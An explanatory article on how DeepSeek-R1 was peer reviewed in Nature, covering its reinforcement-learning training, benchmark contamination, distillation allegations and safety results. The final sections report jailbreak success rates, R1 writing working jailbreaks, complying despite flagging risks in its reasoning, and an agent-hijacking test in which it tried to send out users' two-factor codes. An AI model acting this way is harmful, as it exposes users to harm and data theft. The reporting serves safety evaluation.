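# DeepSeek-R1 in Nature: peer review of a frontier AI model

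## How AI companies report their models, and how R1 came to be reviewed

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released it in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. It scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI was then selling. On 17 September 2025 the journal Nature published a paper on R1 after peer review, in which outside specialists examined the manuscript for the journal's editors, and DeepSeek answered the specialists' comments and revised the manuscript.

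Peer review is routine for a result in chemistry but unusual for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies mostly describe such models in documents that they write, check and publish themselves.

### Who checks the documents

The documents go by several overlapping names. A "technical report" or "system card" is a company's own description of its model. A "preprint" is any paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free repository at Cornell University. R1's first description, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), was both a technical report and a preprint, and a revised version later became a journal paper.

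| Document | Usual contents | Who checks it before release | Who can demand changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | How the company built the model, and its scores on benchmarks (standard tests) | The company's own staff | Nobody outside the company |
| System card | The model's abilities, its risks and the company's safety tests | The company's staff, sometimes with outside testers it has invited | Nobody outside the company |
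| Preprint | Whatever the authors would put in a paper | The repository's moderators, for topic and form only | Moderators can refuse to post it, but do not judge whether the results are right |
| Journal paper | A claim, the methods and the evidence, often with a long supplement | Editors and the outside reviewers they choose | The editor, on the reviewers' advice, as a condition of publication |

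A journal has limited power over what a company reports. An editor can refuse to publish a paper until the authors add an experiment or drop a claim, but can't make a company hand over its training data, and the company can always withdraw the paper and post it elsewhere. Reviewers don't retrain a frontier model from scratch to see whether they get the same result. They work from the manuscript and whatever else the authors make available.

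Academics have complained for some time about technical reports that are not peer reviewed. The South China Morning Post, in *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), reported criticism that such reports lack scientific rigour. It quoted Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, who hoped that developers would go beyond reports and system cards "with few details". The R1 preprint itself relied on unreviewed reports to compare R1 with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had difficulty getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports.

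### R1 and its training

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that DeepSeek had already built by ordinary pretraining on text. According to the supplementary information to the Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the V3 model came out in December 2024 and has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Only 37 billion of them are active for each token, or fragment of text. The pretraining data contained 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code.

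A base model continues text but makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained to imitate worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it then produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward often comes from another model trained on human preferences.

DeepSeek tried training a model without first having it imitate human-written answers. It argues in the supplement that such answers are not always good teaching material, because people tend to leave out the places where they stopped, checked and changed their minds. A model that imitates them may never learn to check itself. So DeepSeek trained V3-Base directly with reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can verify, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

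The model received a reward if its mathematics answer matched the known solution or its code passed the test cases. It received a second reward, for format, if it set out its reasoning in a labelled block before the final answer, but neither reward depended on the quality of that reasoning.

To turn rewards into learning, DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

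advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 3 answers in a group of 15 are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the format reward). The mean reward is then 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. To limit these changes, DeepSeek capped how much a single update could gain by shifting an answer's probability and penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which the company refreshed from time to time.

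The more common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This takes a lot of computing power, and the prediction is hard to make well when the first model may change course halfway through. DeepSeek compared the two methods on mathematics problems using a much smaller model, with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but nearly matched GRPO after DeepSeek tuned it. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs less computing power and is easier to use.

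If all 15 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the scheme needs a base model that already guesses right some of the time. DeepSeek similarly says that the mathematics and code in V3-Base's training data gave the model plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen.

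An experiment in the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint also suggests that reinforcement learning achieves much less when it starts from a weaker model. DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a smaller base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-32B-Base, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. A model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's outputs, a technique called distillation, solved 72.6%.

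R1-Zero could solve hard problems, but people found its output difficult to read, partly because it drifted between Chinese and English in the middle of an argument. DeepSeek built R1 to fix that, and it brought imitation back in to do so. The preprint describes four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a "cold start" set of readable worked solutions, each ending in a summary.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered the model's scores, and DeepSeek accepted the loss for the sake of legibility.
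3. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model, keeping only correct answers, and added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned that on all 800,000.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as judged by models of human preference.

News reports tend to confuse R1 with R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a news story from Nature, credits R1 to "pure reinforcement learning". That phrase describes R1-Zero, whereas R1, the model that millions of people downloaded, was also trained to imitate plenty of examples, many of them generated by its own earlier versions.

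The preprint reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1 and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant that DeepSeek had made from the same base. R1 scored a little lower than o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%), and a little higher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (97.3% against 96.4%).

DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Scientific American reported that by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, more than any other open-weight model there. Open weights matter for peer review because a reviewer who doubts a benchmark score can run the model and measure it. Reviewers can't do this in the same way with a model that is available only through a company's website and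 may change from week to week. Open weights don't show how the model was made, though, and DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

### From preprint to journal

Until then DeepSeek had reported its models the way its competitors did. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, counted five papers that the company posted on arXiv between 2024 and 2025, including the R1 preprint. DeepSeek departed from this practice on 14 February 2025, weeks after the release, when it submitted a manuscript on R1 to Nature. The South China Morning Post reports that eight reviewers examined it over several rounds and that Yu Wu, DeepSeek's head of language-model alignment, handled the correspondence with them. Besides Kambhampati, at least one other reviewer has spoken publicly: Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face. Nature published the paper on 17 September,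 seven months after submission.

Seven months is quick for a contested paper in a leading journal but slow by the standards of AI development. R1 was in public use the whole time, so the review could change what DeepSeek said about the model but not whether DeepSeek released it.

The text changed between the January preprint and the Nature version. R1-Zero scored 71.0% on AIME 2024 in the preprint, but 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark in Nature's press release (the Japanese version from Nature Asia). R1's score is 79.8% in both. A reference to "the R1 paper" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

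Outsiders can follow the argument between DeepSeek and its reviewers because Nature published it. Referee reports, the written comments to which authors must reply, are confidential in most fields. Nature (2025) noted in a June editorial that it has required peer review for all its research articles only since 1973. Only since 2020 have authors been able to choose to publish the reports and their own replies with the paper. Publication is now automatic for accepted papers submitted from 16 June 2025, as the publisher, Springer Nature, explained in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). Reviewers stay anonymous unless they choose to be named.

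Nature received the R1 manuscript four months before the cut-off, when publishing the reviewer exchanges was still optional. The exchanges appeared in full, so DeepSeek's authors must have agreed to publish them. They could have had the prestige of a Nature paper while keeping the criticism private. A company that submits a model paper to Nature today no longer has that option, although the reviewers' reports stay confidential if the paper isn't published.

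### Was R1 the first?

R1 was not, strictly speaking, the first major large language model (LLM) to be peer reviewed, but much of the attention to the paper rested on the claim that it was. Scientific American described R1 as "thought to be the first major LLM to undergo the peer-review process."

R1 was not the first major language model to be peer reviewed, or the first to have its reviews published. The clearest earlier example is GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020 and the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was reviewed at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and the four reviews are public on the paper's NeurIPS page. One reviewer wanted it to win the best-paper award. Another marked it as not reproducible, because only a few large laboratories could repeat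 the work, and objected that OpenAI had left a significant flaw to the appendix, a bug that had let some test questions leak into the training data. A third saw little scientific insight in making an existing design bigger. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its experimental findings, while acknowledging in the meta-review, the summary that explains the decision, that the contribution was "largely engineering".

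Like GPT-3, Google's BERT, a language model that researchers took up very widely, appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, in 2019. R1 was not the first language model described in a journal either. In 2023, more than two years before the R1 paper, the Journal of Machine Learning Research published *PaLM*, Google's account of a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 6,144 of the company's own chips. Nature published a paper on Med-PaLM, a version of PaLM adapted to medical questions, also in 2023.

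Nature's editorial board was more careful, writing in an editorial quoted by the South China Morning Post that "none of the most widely used large language models" had faced independent review "in a research journal". The claim holds only if "most widely used" excludes PaLM, whose weights Google did not release, and Med-PaLM, a specialist system. It also needs the words "in a research journal" to exclude BERT and GPT-3.

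The importance of publishing in a journal rather than at a conference is debatable, because computer scientists publish their best work at conferences, and a NeurIPS paper counts as peer-reviewed by any normal standard in the field. But the two processes differ in how hard reviewers can press the authors. The GPT-3 reviewers judged a paper with an eight-page limit, and OpenAI could answer them only once, in writing. R1's eight reviewers could question DeepSeek over several rounds and check how it had addressed their earlier comments.

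R1 can still be called the first of the most widely used large language models to go through peer review at a research journal. But the review covered the training that turned V3-Base into R1 more than it covered V3-Base itself, which DeepSeek had described in an earlier technical report.

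## What the reviewers questioned and what DeepSeek changed

The review concentrated on the training that made R1, but two of the main doubts about the paper concern the web pages that V3-Base learned from. R1's scores could partly reflect memory if those pages contained the test questions, and some of its ability might come from a competitor if they contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Another dispute concerns DeepSeek's wording, and whether the text R1 writes before it answers should be called thinking.

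According to Scientific American, DeepSeek responded to the reviewers' comments by describing the model less in human terms and clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. The January preprint gave little detail about the data beyond rough totals. The supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the questions DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning: about 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in programming and 15,000 in logic, plus 66,000 general requests such as creative writing and role-play. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether a proof is correct. Of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples, nearly half are mathematics and about a quarter are code.

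### Had R1 already seen the test questions?

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which lets the model score well by recalling them. Kambhampati raised this possibility in Science News, arguing that a fixed set of problems can't show how well a model reasons because it may have memorized the answers from scraped web pages.

DeepSeek writes in the supplement that, as a precaution, it discarded any candidate training passage that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. DeepSeek applied the same filter to the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and says it took the mathematics for those stages only from competitions before 2023.

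The six million texts that the filter discarded are not all leaked test questions. Many would have been harmless, because competition problems share a lot of stock phrasing ("find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers such that" is already eleven words). The filter also misses some harmful texts, since rewording a question as "how many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy" or translating it into Chinese breaks the match but keeps the problem. DeepSeek writes that its measures "ensure" that the results reflect genuine problem-solving, which is too strong a claim for a ten-word filter. It then concedes that the filter can't catch paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may therefore be contaminated.

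The 2024 cut-off also favors DeepSeek. R1's best-known score is on AIME 2024, which took place at the start of that year, while V3-Base's knowledge runs to July 2024. Discussions of the contest could therefore have entered the training data in the months between.

A test written after a model's release is stronger evidence because nobody has to trust the filter or the company's account of its data. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025, so it can't have trained them on questions written later. AIME 2025 meets this standard because its two exams took place on 6 and 12 February, according to the benchmark notes in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

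R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 AIME problems on average, compared with 12.0 for OpenAI's o1. That difference is weak evidence of which model is better. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3, which solved 3.3, is more useful. R1 and V3 both inherited V3-Base's web data, and neither could have seen the contest, so memory of its questions can't explain the eight-problem gap between them. DeepSeek submitted its manuscript to Nature two days after the second AIME exam, so it probably added this test during the review.

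The other recent tests are weaker evidence, because the questions came out before R1 did:

| Test | When it took place | After V3-Base's cut-off (July 2024)? | After R1's release (January 2025)? | R1's score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Early 2024 | No | No | 79.8% | o1: 79.2% |
| 366 problems from 93 mathematics contests | During 2024 | Some | No | 61.8% | GPT-4o: 24.7% |
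| LiveCodeBench (programming) | August 2024 to January 2025 | Yes | At most a few problems | 65.9% | o1: 63.4% |
| AMC 12, the qualifying round for the AIME | November 2024 | Yes | No | 143.7 of 150 | o1: 141.0 |
| AIME 2025 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 11.3 of 15 | o1: 12.0 |

DeepSeek combines the last two rows into the index that decides which students may enter the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The index is the AMC score plus ten times the AIME score. R1 gets 256.7, a little above the qualifying mark of 251.5. More than half of R1's total comes from the AMC, where a sceptic still has to trust DeepSeek's account of its training data.

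Outsiders have also tested R1 on contests held after its release. The MathArena project tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, and *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces MathArena's results for R1 on four contests from 2025. R1 scored 70.0% on the AIME, 80.8% on Brown University's contest, 67.0% on Stanford's and 41.7% on the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT).

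R1's score on AIME 2025 is about ten points below its score on AIME 2024. *MathArena* (2025), the project's paper, found that many models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would suggest, often by 10% to 20%, and took this as a sign of contamination. R1's drop is modest by comparison, and part of it may be because the 2025 problems were harder. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 fell further. The 32-billion-parameter version went from 72.6% to 60.0%, and the 14-billion one from 69.7% to 49.2%. DeepSeek built both on Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pretraining data it could not filter. The larger drops are consistent with contamination, although small models may also be worse at unfamiliar problems.

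Even a new contest can include problems that resemble older ones. The MathArena researchers found that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems were already online in a similar form, compared with only one from HMMT.

Still, the 2025 results are good enough to rule out the claim that R1 can do little more than repeat answers it has seen. But nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much memory contributed to its scores on older tests such as MATH-500, because that would require the training data. A critic complains about the lack of disclosure about this data, among other things, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a site run by Nature's publisher.

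### Did DeepSeek train R1 on OpenAI's outputs?

Suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models arose within days of R1's release. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had said OpenAI had evidence of it. If R1 had secretly learned from OpenAI's worked examples, that would damage DeepSeek's reputation and undermine the paper's main scientific claim, that a model can learn to reason without such examples to imitate.

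DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. This denial is fairly narrow, since it covers only reasoning examples, not every kind of OpenAI output. It is also fairly plausible, because OpenAI hid the raw steps that o1 wrote before answering and showed users a summary at most. DeepSeek couldn't simply have collected those steps, though it could have collected final answers.

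DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained "a significant number" of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says it used no synthetic data and didn't deliberately add OpenAI's outputs during the "cooldown", the final phase of pretraining.

This admission matters because R1's training built on correct answers that V3-Base could already produce. If V3-Base learned to produce them partly from text written by OpenAI's models, then those models contributed to R1's abilities, even if DeepSeek copied nothing on purpose. Scientific American pointed out that most other language models trained on the recent web are in the same position.

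DeepSeek also reported an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The model's training data therefore couldn't have contained o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of AIME 2024 and 18.1% of AIME 2025. Qwen's own fine-tuned version of the model solved 7.9% and 4.6%.

So the method works to some extent without help from o1. But the model solves only a fifth of the problems, far fewer than R1, and August 2024 is too late to exclude text from GPT-4 and OpenAI's other older models, which people had been posting online for well over a year. The result also seems at odds with another passage in the supplement, where DeepSeek says its early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Qwen2-Math's extensive training on mathematics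 may explain the difference, but DeepSeek doesn't discuss it.

Huan Sun, the Ohio State computer scientist, told Scientific American that DeepSeek's rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

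Tunstall argues that if other groups get strong reasoning from reinforcement learning alone, then copying isn't necessary to explain R1, and the scientific claim holds whatever DeepSeek did. But replications can't show whether DeepSeek did copy. Evidence either way could be in DeepSeek's training records or in OpenAI's logs of who had been using its models.

OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek was using distillation to train the next generation of R1, and that it had detected new methods designed to evade its defences. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, adds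 that DeepSeek employees allegedly used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

All this concerns what DeepSeek did after R1. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (October 2026) also concerns that period, and covers a report that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 had benefited from distilling a current OpenAI model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra long after R1, so this can't be direct evidence about R1's training, but it may reasonably make people less inclined to take DeepSeek's word about 2024.

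In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve the model. But external data doesn't have to come from OpenAI, and DeepSeek's published account of R1 mentions plenty from other sources, such as problems from programming-contest websites.

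People use "distillation" to mean different things, which is part of the difficulty. The Reuters report on the memo describes it as having an established model grade a newer model's answers. That is different from copying examples, and DeepSeek's denial to the referees doesn't obviously cover grading. The supplement names DeepSeek's own V3 as a grader for some of R1's fine-tuning data.

### Do the written steps show how R1 reaches its answers?

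The January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* described R1-Zero in human terms. In its best-known passage, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an algebra problem when it wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started over. DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to give a problem "more thinking time", and as an illustration of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

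Kambhampati objects to this reading because the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. If R1-Zero tries three useless approaches before one that leads to the correct answer, training gives all four equal credit and makes each more likely. He told Science News that it is strange to train on outcomes alone and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process."

A partial answer is that, over thousands of problems, steps that help should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so training can favour them on average even if it can't identify them in any one answer. That is a reason to expect useful text, but it doesn't support the claim Kambhampati rejects, that the text accurately describes what the model is doing.

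Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) set out the case at length in *Position* and suggest the neutral name "intermediate tokens" for what companies call reasoning or thinking. They don't dispute that writing these tokens improves the answers. Their main evidence that the content may not matter comes from small models they trained to write out the working of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a route through a maze. A program can check that working line by line, which nobody can do with R1's pages of prose.

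The models often found a correct route even when their working was invalid. The researchers then trained more models on examples that paired each maze with the working for a different maze. Accuracy stayed high and sometimes rose. It dipped only when the training data mixed correct and mismatched working, so a consistent pattern seemed to matter more than a meaningful one. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the method used for R1, improved the routes without necessarily making the working more valid.

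These experiments show that a model's steps can help it even when they are nonsense, but not that R1's steps are nonsense. A small model trained only on mazes is very different from a 671-billion-parameter model trained on a large part of the web, and the authors accept that they can't test the steps of general-purpose models directly.

DeepSeek's evidence is mostly word counts. Three people drew up a list of ten "reflective" words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "check" and "but", and DeepSeek counted them in R1-Zero's output during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

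The sevenfold figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it doesn't adjust for answer length, and R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Longer answers contain more of every common word, including "but". The late surge in "wait" is harder to explain by length, because the answers lengthened steadily. The surge is good evidence that training changed how the model writes. Testing whether "wait" marks a real check would require an intervention, such as deleting the passage after it and seeing whether the answer gets worse.

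DeepSeek also points to the length of R1's output. On 2024 contest problems, R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for the easy ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, which DeepSeek interprets as the model thinking longer when it needs to. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that R1's training spreads the reward evenly over an answer's tokens in a way that encourages long answers even when a problem doesn't need them. In their own experiments, the link between length and difficulty broke down on unfamiliar problems. A model trained on complicated mazes often produced very long working when given an open space with no walls.

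The wording matters in practice because people tend to trust an answer more when they see what looks like the reasoning behind it. In an experiment, Kambhampati and colleagues found that showing people a model's intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, made them more likely to accept wrong answers. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek explains in the supplement that this was a product decision, made because users find a first-person style more engaging. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's output in a conversational voice, and a language model then produced more examples like them. DeepSeek now acknowledges that the style may elicit "unwarranted trust", and says that the vivid reasoning patterns mainly reflect its own engineering rather than humanlike intelligence.

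This substantial concession applies to the version that the public uses. Kambhampati and colleagues go further, claiming that making the steps readable reduced the model's accuracy. DeepSeek's figures only partly support this. R1 did worse than R1-Zero on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%), but slightly better on AIME 2024 and much better on programming.

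Much of the humanlike language remained after the review. In the supplement, DeepSeek devotes a chapter to R1-Zero's "self-evolution", calls the intermediate text "thinking tokens", and describes the model as permitted "to think for a long time". Judging by Science News's account of the published paper, the "aha moment" stayed in as well. In the preprint, DeepSeek claimed that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". The supplement includes a similar claim that the small Qwen model can "autonomously develop advanced reasoning strategies", though some forty pages earlier DeepSeek warns readers not to take R1's style as a sign of "autonomous problem-solving capabilities".

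## What the paper disclosed about safety and training cost

In the Nature paper, DeepSeek published a safety assessment of about ten pages and a figure for R1's training cost, neither of which it had provided in January. It did at least part of the safety work during the review, since it took some of the scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, two months after submitting the manuscript.

### R1 with and without its filter

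The safety assessment is in section 4.3 of the supplementary information to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its "risk control system", an external filter that checks conversations on DeepSeek's own service. After each turn, the filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of eleven safety standards, and V3's output determines whether the service withdraws the answer. The standards cover weapons, fraud and suicide, but also compliance with "local policies" and predictions of stock market crashes, so a withdrawn answer isn't necessarily dangerous. DeepSeek published its full instructions to V3, but not the keyword list.

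The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers and is not part of the downloadable model. Anyone who runs R1 on their own machine, or uses it through a company that hasn't added a filter, gets the unfiltered version. The unfiltered results are therefore the relevant ones for R1's millions of downloads. DeepSeek recommends that developers add a similar filter. This is good advice for a company that wants a safe product, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the filter out.

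| Test | What the number measures | R1 with filter | R1 without filter | V3 without filter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six public benchmarks | Average safety score (higher is better) | 95.0 | 85.9 | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| In-house set of 1,120 questions | Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 8.5% | 25.2% | 17.6% | 10.7% |
| Questions in 50 languages | Safety score (higher is better) | 85.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 88.3 |
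| Jailbreaks | Unsafe answers (lower is better) | 4.3% | 85.9% | 36.4% | 26.2% |

The number 85.9 appears three times by coincidence. It is a fairly good score in the first and third rows and a very bad one in the last.

### DeepSeek's conclusions and its tables

The six public benchmarks cover dangerous requests, social bias, hostile questioning and needless refusals, among other things. DeepSeek ran two of them itself and took the scores for the other four from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford University. DeepSeek concludes that R1 is about as safe as other frontier models, which is true only of the filtered version. R1's average is slightly above those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with the filter, but the lowest in the comparison without it. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* reported that DeepSeek's models did slightly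 better than o1 and GPT-4o on standard safety tests, without mentioning that this depends on the filter.

The whole difference between R1's filtered average of 95.0 and its unfiltered average of 85.9 comes from one benchmark, HarmBench, on which it scored 89.3 with the filter and 35.0 without it. For each of the other five benchmarks, the supplement gives a single score, which DeepSeek used in both averages. Readers can't tell whether the filter made any difference on those five, so the unfiltered average could be too high.

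DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright. For example, R1 wrote out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, which counts as unsafe. But HarmBench also covers other areas, and DeepSeek doesn't report how many of R1's failures involved copyright. R1 failed 65% of the test, so unless about two-thirds of the questions concern copyright, it must have complied with other harmful requests too.

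Some of the unsafe material was in the steps that R1 writes before its answer. DeepSeek reports that hiding those steps raises R1's unfiltered HarmBench score from 35.0 to 58.0, which is still below V3's 67.0. People who run R1 themselves can read the steps, so 35.0 is the better guide for them.

The scoring also favored the filter. DeepSeek counted every blocked request as a safe response, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench. DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual grading model with GPT-4o because it found the smaller grader unreliable. That may well have improved the grading, but it means these scores aren't comparable with HarmBench results published elsewhere.

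The in-house test is more informative because it separates refusals from safe answers. DeepSeek chose 28 topics in four groups, wrote 20 questions on each in Chinese and translated them into English. GPT-4o labelled every response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek compared a sample of these labels with human judgments and found more than 95% agreement. An error rate of a few percent can't explain the difference between 25.2% and 8.5% unsafe answers, but it could easily change the order of filtered R1 (8.5%) and o1 (9.0%).

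DeepSeek writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behavior. Its own figures are:

| Group of questions | Unsafe, without filter | Unsafe, with filter | Refused, without filter | Refused, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and prejudice | 19.7% | 9.1% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Illegal and criminal behavior | 28.9% | 6.6% | 8.6% | 39.1% |
| Harmful behavior | 32.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 29.0% |
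| Moral and ethical issues | 16.9% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 13.1% |

Eleven of the 28 topics, with 440 questions in total, concern illegal behavior. Without the filter, as in the version people download, R1 answered about 127 of these questions (29%) unsafely. No other model in the comparison did worse on this group. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 22.5% of the questions and Claude to 14.1%. DeepSeek's praise for R1's safety fits only the filtered service, which reduced unsafe answers largely by refusing 39.1% of the questions.

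For the test in 50 languages, DeepSeek translated the same questions, but only a sample of them for the less common languages, for a total of 9,330. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. A model that refused every question would therefore score 80%, more than unfiltered R1 (74.2%) or GPT-4o (75.2%), so the scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how well a model handles sensitive questions. DeepSeek concludes that R1 has no obvious weakness in any particular language, because it never scored below 60, a threshold DeepSeek chose itself. Unfiltered R1's scores ranged from 66.8 in Vietnamese to 84.1 in Urdu.

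R1's worst results came from jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time and refused 1.9%. With the filter, unsafe answers fell to 4.3%, but refusals rose to 87.3%. The filter protected the service by blocking most of these conversations, but it didn't make R1 itself safer.

DeepSeek attributes the problem to openness, arguing that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because people run them without a filter. The lack of a filter explains why nothing caught R1's unsafe answers, but not why R1 gave so many. V3 is also open, shares R1's base model and had no filter in this comparison, yet only 36.4% of its answers were unsafe. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model (29.7%) did about as well as OpenAI's closed GPT-4o (30.4%). Something in the training that turned V3-Base into R1 is the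 more likely cause.

### What outside tests found

Outsiders had reported R1's weakness to jailbreaks before DeepSeek submitted its manuscript. Fortune (2025) covered a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but the result is broadly in line with the 85.9% DeepSeek later measured on a much larger set.

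*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of R1's behavior, found some evidence that R1 is "substantially less safe" than V3. DeepSeek's figures also show R1 as less safe in every row of the first table above. The study suggests that R1 had little safety training, and raises the question of whether training a model to reason makes it less safe. It also found that R1 can write jailbreaks that work on itself and on other companies' models. DeepSeek tested R1 only as the target of such attacks.

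A more favorable outside result comes from *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which found that jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1 than against any other open model it tested, although all the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, did poorly. Success rates evidently depend heavily on which attacks and rival models researchers choose. The same study describes cases in which R1 noted a safety problem in its intermediate steps but still did what the user asked.

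The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 30 September 2025, thirteen days after the Nature paper. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That model was R1-0528, an updated version of R1, so the 94% isn't a result for the model in the Nature paper.

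CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert a model from the task its user gave it. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) reported that the original R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights, so these results, like DeepSeek's unfiltered results, apply to the models as downloaded.

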